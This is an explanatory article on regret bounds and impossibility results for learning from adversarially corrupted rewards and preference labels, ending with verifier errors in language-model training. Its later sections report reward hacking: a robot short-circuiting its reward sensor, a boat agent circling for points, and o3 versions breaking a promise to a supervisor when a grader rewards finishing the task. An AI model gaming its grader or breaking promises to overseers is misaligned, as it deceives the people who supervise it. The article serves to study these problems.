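# Learning guarantees under adversarially corrupted rewards and preference labels

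## Background: learning from feedback, and how corruption is measured

Many computer systems learn by trial and feedback. They take an action, receive either a number that scores it (a reward) or a person's judgment of which of two options is better (a preference label), and adjust what they do next. Feedback can be deliberately misleading. Competitors post fake reviews, bots imitate customers, and some people who rate a chatbot's answers may rate them wrongly on purpose. A learning guarantee under adversarial corruption is a theorem that puts an upper bound on how much a learner can lose when someone alters part of its feedback.

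In all of these theorems, the clean reward is what the learner is meant to maximise, and the observed reward is what the learner receives after someone may have altered it.

### Bandits and regret

The simplest model is the multi-armed bandit. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one of K actions and sees a reward for that action only. The reward for action a is random, between 0 and 1, with a mean μ(a) that the learner does not know. The gap of action a is Δ(a) = μ* − μ(a), where μ* is the highest mean. Δ alone denotes the gap between the best action and the runner-up.

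Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) added a limited adversary to this model in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, with online advertising as a leading example. A platform picks an ad for each page view and earns money if the visitor clicks. It does not know the click rates, so it must split page views between ads that have done well so far and ads it has hardly tried. In click fraud, a bot can run searches that trigger a certain ad and never click on it, so the ad looks worse than it is and a competitor's ad takes its place. A few false observations at the start can do lasting harm, because standard algorithms base most of their decisions on a short early trial phase.

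Regret is how much less reward the learner collects than the best fixed action would have collected. If the learner plays aₜ in round t, its regret after T rounds is

regret = Σₜ (μ* − μ(aₜ)).

Suppose one ad draws clicks on 5% of views and another on 3%. The gap is 0.02, so a platform that shows the worse ad in 100,000 of its 1,000,000 views has a regret of 2,000 clicks. On uncorrupted data, good algorithms keep regret to the order of √(KT) even on the hardest instances, which is about 1,400 for two ads and a million views. (This and the other round figures below leave out constants and logarithms.) Such regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round goes to zero. If regret is instead proportional to T, the learner keeps losing clicks at the same average rate however long it runs.

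Researchers call this formula pseudo-regret because it uses mean rewards. Others use the rewards actually received. Lykouris and colleagues also prefer bounds that hold with high probability to bounds on an average, since runs with large negative regret can cancel out runs with large regret in an average.

### Regret in clean and in observed rewards

Once someone alters rewards, "the reward the learner collects" has two readings. Write rₜ(a) for the clean reward of action a in round t and oₜ(a) for the observed one. Then

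clean regret = maxₐ Σₜ [rₜ(a) − rₜ(aₜ)],

observed regret = maxₐ Σₜ [oₜ(a) − oₜ(aₜ)].

Let cₜ be the largest change the adversary makes to any action's reward in round t, and let C be the sum of the cₜ. For any fixed action, corruption changes the action's total reward and the learner's total reward by at most C each, so it changes the difference between them by at most 2C. Regret is the maximum of this difference over all actions, so it also changes by at most 2C when computed from the corrupted rewards instead of the original ones. If C = 10,000 over a million rounds, the two regrets differ by at most 20,000, or 0.02 per round.

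Whether to count observed or clean rewards depends on what the adversary changes. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, counts observed rewards if the adversary changes the outcomes themselves and clean rewards if it changes only what the learner sees. For Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, the choice depends on whether a fake ad click counts as a benefit. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, favor clean rewards for click fraud and fake reviews, since nobody running a recommendation site wants to do well by the standards of fake reviewers.

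The choice between clean and observed regret matters because the gap of up to 2C can be large. Gupta and colleagues describe two actions, one with a reward of 0 in every round and the other with a reward of 1, and an adversary who swaps the two rewards in each round with probability 1/2. The actions now look identical, so no learner can do better than guess. Over T = 1,000,000 rounds, the total corruption and the clean regret are each about 500,000. The observed regret is only on the order of √T, about 1,000, because neither action has a higher observed reward on average. A theorem about observed regret can thus hold at any level of corruption while the learner fails at its real task.

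Ito's own result, for prediction with expert advice, shows the same thing at a milder level of corruption. In this relative of the bandit problem, the learner sees every action's reward after each round. The observed regret is of order (log K)/Δ + √(C(log K)/Δ), which comes to about 500 with K = 10, Δ = 0.1 and C = 10,000. Converting to clean regret adds a term of order C, or 10,000, and Ito notes that linear growth in C is the best possible for clean regret. The same algorithm may therefore have a bound that grows with √C for observed regret and with C for clean regret. From here on, regret without a qualifier means clean regret.

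### Decisions over several steps

In many tasks an action also changes the situation the learner faces next. A Markov decision process (MDP) models this with a set of states, K actions, a reward for each state and action, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. In the episodic version, the learner takes H steps and then starts again. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state at each step, and its value is its average total reward per episode. Regret over T episodes is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy the learner used, summed over the episodes. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) computes both values in the uncorrupted MDP, so its regret is clean regret. A bandit is an MDP with one state and one step.

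In a course of medical treatment modeled as an MDP, the state is the patient's condition, the action is the prescription, and the reward is the improvement at each visit. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, list patients who do not follow their prescriptions as an everyday source of corruption. A patient who skips the medication corrupts both the recorded reward and the next state, because the illness progresses as it would without the medication. Corruption in an MDP can therefore affect transitions as well as rewards, so a theorem must specify which it allows.

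The gap between different measures of regret also depends on how rewards are scaled. In that paper, the reward at each step is at most 1, so the total over an episode of H steps is at most H, and C is the number of corrupted episodes. Regret that includes the corrupted episodes as they were played can exceed clean regret by up to CH. For example, 100 corrupted episodes of 10 steps can add 1,000. Wei and colleagues cap each step's reward at 1/H, which limits an episode's total reward to 1 and removes the factor H.

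### Learning from pairwise comparisons

People often find it easier to pick the better of two options than to give either a score. In a dueling bandit, the learner offers two options per round and receives a preference label. A chatbot collects such labels when it shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and a malicious user can click on the worse one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, infers rewards from such labels and then trains a policy on those rewards.

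To get from labels to rewards, the theory needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If options a and b have clean rewards r(a) and r(b), a person prefers a with probability

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

When two options have equal rewards, the labeler prefers each with probability 0.5. The probability of preferring the higher-reward option is about 0.73 at a reward difference of 1 and about 0.95 at a difference of 3. It depends only on the difference, so the absolute level of the rewards cannot be inferred from labels. At a difference of 1, even an honest labeler prefers the worse option in more than a quarter of comparisons.

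The function σ is an example of a link function, which turns a reward difference into a probability of preference. The steeper the link function, the more clearly a small change in reward shows up in the labels. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, write κ for a positive lower bound on the slope over all possible reward differences. The best choice of κ is the smallest slope. For the Bradley–Terry model the slope is 0.25 at a difference of 0, about 0.105 at a difference of 2 and below 0.007 at a difference of 5. Their general regret bound has κ in the denominator, so the bound is about 9.5 times as large as with κ = 1 if differences can reach 2, and about 150 times as large if they can reach 5.

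Di and colleagues define the regret in a round as twice the best available reward minus the sum of the rewards of the two options the learner shows. This regret is zero only when both options are as good as the best one, and comparing them then gives the learner no information. A flipped label changes the learner's estimates but not the options' true rewards, so it is natural to measure regret with the true rewards.

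### Limits on the amount of corruption

Every positive result assumes some limit on the adversary, because if an adversary could alter rewards freely and without trace, the observed rewards might have no connection to the clean ones. Researchers set this limit in four main ways.

The first measure is a total budget C, the sum of the sizes of all changes to the rewards over the whole run. With a budget of 100, the adversary can change 100 rewards by 1 each, or 10,000 rewards by 0.01 each.

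Others count the altered rounds and ignore the size of each change. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues count altered episodes. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) studies a learner that infers someone's goal by watching their choices, and defines C as the number of rounds in which the observed choice was not the best one for that goal. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total budget cannot exceed the count. The count can be far larger than the budget, because an adversary who changes every reward by a thousandth alters all T rounds on a budget of T/1,000. Di and colleagues point out that the two measures are equal for preference labels, because a flip always has size 1.

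For a dataset that already exists, corruption is usually limited to a fraction ε of the data. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026), an attacker reads all N comparisons and can then rewrite up to εN of them, changing both the labels and the descriptions of the options.

The fourth limit restricts where corruption can occur rather than when. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) discuss a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. They assume that at most q states are corrupt in this way, and that the designers may have made certain other states safe. They rejected the alternative of capping the error in each state because, in cases like the shower, the observed reward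 is at its maximum while the clean reward is small or zero.

Some of these measures convert easily into one another. Suppose an adversary flips 1% of T = 1,000,000 preference labels. Then ε = 0.01, and the number of altered rounds and C = εT are both 10,000. Since √T = 1,000, the corruption term in a regret bound of the form √T + C is ten times the term for learning without corruption. If the learner collects more labels and the adversary keeps flipping 1% of them, C grows in proportion to T. A bound linear in C then no longer guarantees that the average regret per round goes to zero, only that it falls to at most a level proportional to ε. Such a bound gives sublinear regret only if C grows more slowly than T.

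The number of corrupt states, q, cannot be converted into C without further assumptions. The robot's house has one corrupt state, the shower, but a robot that spends a million steps there receives a million false rewards. With q = 1, C can be anything from 0 to T.

### What the adversary sees before acting

A strong adversary decides what to alter after seeing the learner's action, while a weak adversary must decide before the learner draws it. In the model of Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, the weak adversary still sees all past choices, the clean rewards of the current round and the probability of each action, but not the action drawn.

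An attack needs less corruption if the adversary sees the learner's action before corrupting the reward. Suppose a learner shows a certain ad with probability 1/1,000 in each of a million rounds, every visitor shown the ad would click, and an adversary wants every click to be recorded as no click. A strong adversary, who sees the action first, falsifies the reward only when the ad appears, which is about 1,000 times. A weak adversary can't tell when the ad will appear, so it has to falsify the ad's reward in all 1,000,000 rounds. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, make the same comparison for an adversary who hides the best action. They also observe that seeing the action first defeats randomisation, the usual defence. If the learner never randomises, a weak adversary who knows its algorithm can work out the next action in advance, so the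 learner is no better off than against a strong one.

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) shows how much an adversary can gain by seeing the action before corrupting the reward. Many bandit algorithms divide each observed reward by the probability of the action that produced it, so that rarely tried actions get a fair estimate. If that probability is 0.01, changing the observed reward by 1 shifts the estimate by 100. With a weak adversary, which can't see the action first, this shift happens only one time in a hundred, so it averages 1. A strong adversary can wait until the rare action is chosen and shift the estimate by 100 for each unit of budget it spends.

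One can also express the difference between strong and weak adversaries by how corruption is counted. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) lets the adversary specify a change for every action and compares two sums. C adds up the changes to the actions the learner took, while C∞ adds up each round's largest change to any action. A guarantee in terms of C is equivalent to one against a strong adversary, and a guarantee in terms of C∞ is equivalent to one against a weak adversary. Because C is never larger than C∞, a bound in C is stronger than an otherwise identical bound in C∞.

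### Whether the learner knows the budget

Some algorithms need C, or an upper limit on it, as an input. They give their observations less weight to allow for the most corruption the adversary could have caused. An input that is too high makes the algorithm learn more slowly than necessary. If the input is too low, the adversary may mislead the algorithm completely, and Wang and colleagues warn that regret can then be linear.

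In practice hardly anyone knows C. How much this weakens the possible guarantees depends on the adversary, and the loss is large when the adversary is strong. Bogunovic and colleagues proved that if an algorithm guarantees regret of at most R on uncorrupted data, there is a problem on which a corruption budget of 2R forces linear regret. If R is 1,000 over a million rounds, a budget of 2,000 is enough, which amounts to corrupting 0.2% of the rounds by one unit each. The same paper gives an algorithm that takes C as an input and keeps regret sublinear for any budget that, with logarithmic factors included, grows more slowly than T. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023) contains a similar impossibility result for bandits with a continuous range of actions, where neighbouring actions have similar rewards.

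Not knowing C adds little regret when the adversary is weak. The algorithm of Gupta and colleagues does not take C as an input, and its regret grows only linearly with C. Wei and colleagues achieved regret of order √T + C without knowing C in MDPs with finitely many states and actions, when the adversary must choose each episode's corruption using only the history of earlier episodes.

### Notation

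K is always the number of actions, and T the number of rounds or episodes. N is the size of a fixed dataset; where labels arrive one per round, N and T are the same. Several papers use other letters or other names:

| Source | In the source | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Ito | N actions | K actions |
| Ito | oblivious and targeted corruption | weak and strong adversary |
| Wang and colleagues | medium adversary ("corruption") and strong adversary ("attack") | weak and strong adversary |
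| Lykouris and colleagues, on episodic reinforcement learning | K episodes, T steps in total | T episodes, HT steps in total |
| Mandal and colleagues | κ, an upper limit on the slope of the inverse link function | 1/κ |

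## Why unlimited, undetectable corruption cannot be overcome

Suppose an adversary can change any reward by any amount, and nothing marks the false rewards. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that every learning algorithm can then fail badly. The proof is only a few lines long, and its central idea recurs in later impossibility results, including one from 2026 about language models.

### The corrupt reward MDP

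The theorem is about a corrupt reward MDP, which is an ordinary MDP with one extra part. Each state s has a clean reward r(s) between 0 and 1. A corruption function f turns it into the observed reward

o(s) = f(s, r(s)).

When the house robot is in the shower that short-circuits its sensor, f returns 1 regardless of the clean reward. In an uncorrupted state, f returns the clean reward unchanged. Everitt and colleagues also describe a boat-racing game in which a trained agent circled in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and lost every race. The clean reward for circling is zero because the boat makes no progress along the track, but f raises it far above zero.

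The corruption function does not change over time, so a state with a false reward gives the same false reward on every visit. The learner therefore gains no new information by revisiting it.

A "world" here is a full specification of the transitions, clean rewards and corruption function. The learner is given only the set of possible worlds, and its worst-case regret is its largest regret across that set.

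### The No Free Lunch theorem

Let rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. Let the possible worlds include every clean reward function and every corruption function on those values. Then for any policy, any starting state and any number of steps t,

worst-case regret of the policy ≥ ½ × the largest worst-case regret of any policy.

The best learner can do at most twice as well as one designed to fail. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image.

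1. Take any world W, with clean rewards r(s) and corruption function f. Its mirror W′ has the same transitions, clean rewards r′(s) = 1 − r(s), and corruption function f′(s, x) = f(s, 1 − x). W′ is also a possible world, because every such function is allowed.
2. Both worlds give the same observed rewards, since f′(s, r′(s)) = f(s, 1 − (1 − r(s))) = f(s, r(s)) = o(s). A policy can react only to what it observes, so it visits the same states with the same probabilities in both.
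3. At every step, the clean rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. If the policy collects G on average over t steps in W, it collects t − G in W′.
4. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can collect in W. The policy's regret in W is M − G. The policy that does worst in W does best in W′, where it collects t − m. Regret in W′ is therefore (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.
5. The two regrets add up to M − m, whatever G is, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the regret of the worst policy in W. Choosing the W with the largest M − m gives the theorem.

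Suppose the robot spends each of 100 steps in either the shower or the kitchen. It observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. These observations are correct in world A but reversed in world B, where the true reward is 0 in the shower and 1 in the kitchen.

| Policy | Clean reward in A | Clean reward in B | Regret in A | Regret in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the shower | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
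| 70 steps in the shower | 70 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| A coin toss at each step (average) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always in the kitchen | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The regrets in each row add up to 100, so no policy can have a worst-case regret below 50. The coin toss reaches 50, but it ignores the rewards.

With more states, the learner's worst-case regret is higher than the factor of one half suggests. If the robot can move freely among ten rooms, it spends on average at most 10 of its 100 steps in the room it visits least. If that room has a clean reward of 1 and the other nine have 0, the robot's regret is at least 90. Any observed rewards are compatible with this case, because the corruption function can be anything.

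Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising. Their second negative result allows very little corruption, which addresses the possible objection that nobody worries about a world in which every reward is reversed.

### Two corrupt states are enough

This time at most q states are corrupt, and all of them are "risky", meaning that the designers have not made them safe. The environment is also easy in three ways. The learner can get from any state to any other, so it can never get trapped. It can stay in any state indefinitely. And for any level δ, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a clean reward below δ, so at least half of them have a clean reward of 0.5 or more.

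Everitt and colleagues compare two idealised agents. One maximises observed reward. The other is Bayesian: it starts with a probability for each possible world, updates these probabilities as it observes rewards, and maximises expected clean reward. It treats an observed reward purely as evidence, so one might expect it to avoid the shower. Yet for any q of at least 2, up to the number of risky states, there is a set of possible worlds that meets all these conditions and in which both agents have a long-run average regret of

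1 − 1/(number of risky states).

With ten risky states this is 0.9 per step. It is nearly the worst regret possible with rewards between 0 and 1.

For example, an agent might face ten risky rooms and be able to move between any two in one step. It observes rewards of 0.1 in room 1, 0.2 in room 2, and so on up to 1.0 in room 10. If it maximises observed reward, it explores and then settles in room 10. If rooms 1 and 10 are the two corrupt ones, with their clean rewards swapped, the agent collects a clean reward of 0.1 per step forever, when it could have collected 1.0 in room 1. This world is just as "easy" as one without the swap, because high rewards are equally common in both.

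Now suppose the Bayesian agent distrusts perfect scores and settles in room 9, where it observes a reward of 0.9. In another possible world with the same observations, only rooms 1 and 9 are corrupt. The true reward there is 0.1 in room 9 and 1.0 in rooms 1 and 10, so the agent again loses 0.9 per step. Whichever room the agent prefers, that room is the worst choice in some world with at most two corrupt rooms. Moving to a safe state does not help either, because every safe state in the proof has the minimum reward.

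The theorem shows only that such sets of worlds exist, not that both agents fail in every easy environment. The result for the Bayesian agent also requires that its initial probabilities, called the prior, give every possible world some weight. In at least one world, once the agent has seen every room, one room must also have a strictly higher expected clean reward than all the others. Almost all priors meet this second condition, but some that spread probability very evenly do not.

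### Why Bayesian inference does not help

Bayes' rule compares two worlds, A and B, as follows:

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(data | A) / P(data | B)].

If A and B give identical observations, the last ratio is always 1. An agent that initially assigns A nine times the probability of B will still do so after any number of observations.

The Bayesian agent still minimizes expected loss under its prior. Suppose it gives probability 0.9 to the world in which all ten rooms are uncorrupted and 0.1 to the one in which rooms 1 and 10 are swapped. It settles in room 10, with an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 per step. Someone with good reasons for that prior may find this acceptable. But the loss in the swapped world is still 0.9 per step, and a guarantee for every possible world must cover that one, however unlikely it is.

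A preference for simple explanations may not rule out the strange worlds. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it is not enough for a related problem, inferring what a person wants from what they do. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", the procedure that turns the reward function into behavior. Someone who buys coffee every morning may like coffee and choose sensibly, or may hate coffee and always pick what they like least.

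Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds only a few instructions, so the mirrored person is about as simple to describe as the sensible one. Some useless explanations are simpler still, such as one in which the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. The argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. They conclude that the learner needs assumptions about people's goals or rationality that it cannot get from observation alone.

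### The two-world argument

All these results share a structure that does not depend on states or Bayesian agents. Suppose two worlds produce identical observations whatever the learner does. The learner then behaves the same way in both. Suppose also that no action is good in both worlds, so each action's regrets in the two worlds add up to at least d. After T rounds, the two total regrets add up to at least dT, so at least one of them is dT/2 or more. For every T, the average regret per round in that world is therefore at least d/2.

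More data helps only if the observations differ at least slightly between the two worlds. If people prefer option a in 51% of comparisons in one world and 49% in the other, a majority vote over about 7,000 labels identifies the world correctly 95% of the time. If the figure is 50% in both worlds, no number of labels is enough to tell them apart.

The argument also applies to limited corruption, where it implies a minimum error. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) studies an adversary who replaces each reward with probability ε, using values of any size. Two worlds with ε = 0.01 show why some error is unavoidable. In the first, the clean reward is always 0, and the adversary replaces 1% of rewards with 10. In the second, the clean reward is 10 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, and the adversary's replacements follow the same distribution,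 so the distribution of rewards doesn't change. The learner sees 99% zeros and 1% tens in both worlds. The mean clean reward is 0 in the first and 0.1 in the second, so any estimate of it must be wrong by at least 0.05 in one of them.

In this example, the clean rewards in the second world have a standard deviation of about 1, and the means differ by √ε. Maity and Mitra prove a lower bound of this form for Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward after each action in each state, discounted by a factor γ per step. For any estimator and any amount of data, there is a problem on which the error is at least of order σ√ε/(1 − γ) with probability at least 1/4, where σ bounds the standard deviation of the rewards. With σ = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this bound is of order 1.

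### Three meanings of "unbounded"

Corruption can be unlimited in the size of each alteration, the share of readings altered, or how long it persists in particular states. A learner can tolerate alterations of any size if fewer than half of the readings are altered.

If an adversary replaces two of five readings of a reward that is always 0.6 with 1,000,000, the mean rises to about 400,000, but the median, the middle value after sorting, is still 0.6. If the three honest readings are noisy, say 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the adversary can push the median up to 0.7 with two huge values or down to 0.5 with two hugely negative ones, but it cannot push the median outside the range of the honest readings. If it controls three of the five readings, it can set the median to any value.

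Maity and Mitra use the same idea in multi-step problems. If the clean rewards have no noise and ε is below one half, the median reward for each state and action eventually equals the clean reward. With noise, they use half the readings to set cut-offs for extreme values, average the readings in the other half that fall within the cut-offs, and discard any estimate outside a plausible range. One part of the error then shrinks like 1/√T, and another, of order √ε, remains. Neither part depends on how large the false rewards are. The √ε part is inversely proportional to how often the learner visits the rarest combination of state and action, so it is 100 times as large if that combination comes up 1% of the time as it would be if it always came up.

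A large share of false readings is harder for a learner to handle than extreme values are. Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues (2023), in *CRIMED*, study bandits whose rewards follow a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, where each reading is arbitrary with probability ε. Their median-based algorithm works for any ε below one half, with regret that grows only like log T, provided the gap between the actions' mean rewards is too large for the adversary to hide. With a standard deviation of 1, this gap must exceed about 0.28 at ε = 0.1 and 1.9 at ε = 0.4, and the threshold grows without limit as ε approaches one half. At one half, the adversary can make any two actions look alike. Agrawal and colleagues also prove that without a known upper limit on ε, no valid confidence interval for the clean mean is possible, however many readings the learner has.

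Taking the median does not help when corruption is permanently tied to a state, even if false readings are rare overall. Suppose a robot spends 1% of its time in the shower, where every reading is a false 1. Only 1% of all its readings are false, but the median of its shower readings is 1 no matter how many it takes. Maity and Mitra avoid this problem by assuming that corruption is equally likely in every state, so true readings eventually form a majority everywhere.

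When corruption depends on the state, Everitt and colleagues get positive results only with additions such as safe states, observations of one state's reward from another state, or a partly random choice among states with high observed rewards.

### Conspicuous errors and hidden rewards

Another approach is to assume that false rewards differ sharply from the rewards of nearby states. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) requires a measure of distance between states under which clean rewards change gradually. If neighbouring rooms have rewards of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 and the shower between them has 1.0, the jump identifies the shower's reward as false. The two-world argument then fails because the assumption rules out the world in which the jump is genuine. The method depends on a suitable choice of distance, and it would miss a false reward that is similar to those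 of neighbouring states.

More recent work studies rewards that are missing instead of false. In a monitored MDP, a separate process called the monitor decides whether the learner sees each reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) considers all the reward functions that the learner cannot tell apart. If even one reward is never visible, no algorithm can guarantee finding the best policy. The paper's algorithm instead explores until it has seen the rewards it can see, then assumes the rest have the lowest possible value. In the paper's example, one path leads to gold, another to a snake, and a third to either a snake or a treasure worth more than gold, but the learner never sees the third path's outcome. The algorithm learns to take the gold, even if the third path leads to the treasure.

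*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) describes an extreme case, called hopeless, in which every policy is the best one for some reward function that fits the observations. An MDP whose rewards are never visible is hopeless.

Caution works in monitored MDPs because the learner knows which rewards are missing. Kazemipour and colleagues assume that the monitor is truthful, meaning that it either reveals the real reward or shows that it is withholding one. They assume this to exclude cases such as a monitor that always reports 0. In a corrupt reward MDP, the learner cannot tell false rewards from true ones, so it does not know where to be cautious.

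### Language models and their graders

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, apply the two-world argument to training language models with a verifier, an automatic checker that accepts or rejects each answer. For example, a verifier that runs a program on only a few test inputs may accept a program that fails on others. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer, so the only unknown is which accepted answers are wrong.

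The verifier can give the same verdicts in two worlds even though every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Because training uses only these verdicts, each possible training record is equally likely in both worlds, even if the record includes every answer, verdict and internal parameter. A monitor that relies only on the record therefore raises the alarm equally often in both. A correction based only on the record also cannot guarantee fewer wrong answers without risking fewer correct ones, because the same record could come from a world where the wrong answers are correct and the correct ones are wrong.

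Moya and colleagues also trained a small model to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were correct but whose earlier digits were wrong. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the training also used true correctness labels for a randomly chosen quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were correct.

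The impossibility result applies to a monitor with no other knowledge of what a correct answer looks like. A person who can work out the digits has such knowledge, which rules out some of the possible worlds. The amount of protection this gives depends on how often the person, or another model, can recognise a wrong answer.

A similar problem arises when researchers try to identify a trained model's goal. A model that does what its developers intend and one that does whatever scores well with its grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. The second resembles the agent that maximises observed reward in the theory of Everitt and colleagues. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents describe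 a grader that rewards a certain behavior and developers who want the opposite, and the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The difference between the copies' behavior shows whose preferences the model follows.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the job only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% if they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The tendency to side with the grader also rose during training across 14 coding tests with harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks. The model's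 choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and developers, changed little, which counts against the explanation that later versions simply follow documents more closely.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to favor a known party. It usually identified that party, but a model trained to favor users still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the model had moved toward users compared with the original. They also found that a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests was more sensitive to the grader's preferences than the original, with an average shift of 86 percentage points instead of 33.

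These measurements mainly cover coding tasks, and they work only if the model believes the invented documents. In a reply to readers of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a plain-language summary of the work, one of the researchers said the method might stop working with more capable models, which may be better at spotting false information.

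## Random errors and chosen errors

The impossibility results above assume that false rewards follow a fixed, hidden pattern. Random errors do much less damage. A learner can receive a wrong reward for a quarter of its answers and still improve. But an adversary can mislead an ordinary learner by altering fewer than 1% of its rewards at the right moments.

### A threshold for random errors

Take a verifier that gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. It accepts a wrong answer with probability FP (a false positive) and rejects a correct one with probability FN (a false negative), and nothing else about the answer affects these chances. Correct answers then earn 1 − FN on average, and wrong answers earn FP. The difference is

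J = 1 − FP − FN,

which statisticians call Youden's index. With a perfect verifier the difference is 1, so J is the share of the learning signal that survives. If FP = 0.3 and FN = 0.2, correct answers earn 0.8 on average, wrong ones earn 0.3, and J = 0.5.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive how this affects a language model trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes answers with positive scores more likely. Let p be the probability of a wrong answer and η the learning rate.

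1. The average observed reward is q = (1 − p)(1 − FN) + p·FP = 1 − FN − Jp. Since every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is s = √(q(1 − q)).
2. Correct answers outscore wrong ones by J on average before the division by s, and by J/s after it.
3. The update lowers the log-odds of a wrong answer at the rate η·p(1 − p)·J/s. The factor p(1 − p) is there because the comparison needs both correct and wrong answers.
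4. Converting log-odds to a probability brings in p(1 − p) a second time:

dp/dt = −η · (J/s) · p²(1 − p)².

J is the only quantity on the right-hand side that can be negative, so its sign decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, the average drift is zero, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. If a model never solves a prompt (p = 1), p stays at 1 regardless of the verifier.

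In the worked example, a model that gets half its answers wrong has s ≈ 0.50, almost the same as with a perfect verifier, so it learns at about half the speed. Rad and colleagues conclude that training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps, but their formulas give a larger slowdown in the final stage. When nearly all answers are correct, the false negatives keep s from shrinking, and the share of wrong answers falls like 1/t instead of 1/t². Reducing that share to 0.1% takes about 13 times as long as with a perfect verifier.

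The threshold also applies to an ordinary bandit with rewards of 0 or 1. An action with mean clean reward μ has mean observed reward FP + Jμ. As long as J is positive, the best action still has the highest mean observed reward, and the gap Δ shrinks to JΔ.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with 10,239 Python problems for training and 594 for validation. They checked each program against test cases and then flipped verdicts at random. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The table gives the averages of five runs after 1,410 training steps.

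| J | FP | FN | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

When J was slightly below zero, the model lost nearly all of its ability. At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, and the formula accounts for this. If 85% of answers are wrong, s is about 0.44 with only false positives and 0.21 with only false negatives, so learning is about twice as fast when all the errors are false negatives.

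The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually have reached 20.8%. The theory predicts they would, but only without a KL penalty, a common term that penalizes moving far from the starting model. With the penalty, training settles where the reward signal and the penalty balance. That point depends on J, so noise lowers the final accuracy as well as the training speed.

### Error rates of real verifiers

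Most verifiers in use seem to be well above the threshold. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. On a standard set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives J ≈ 0.90. A language model in the same role rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J is 0.50, about the same as in the worked example.

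Some experiments in the review fit the simple model well. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on these problems even when researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. When they flipped the rewards for 50% of the questions, where J = 0, it learned nothing.

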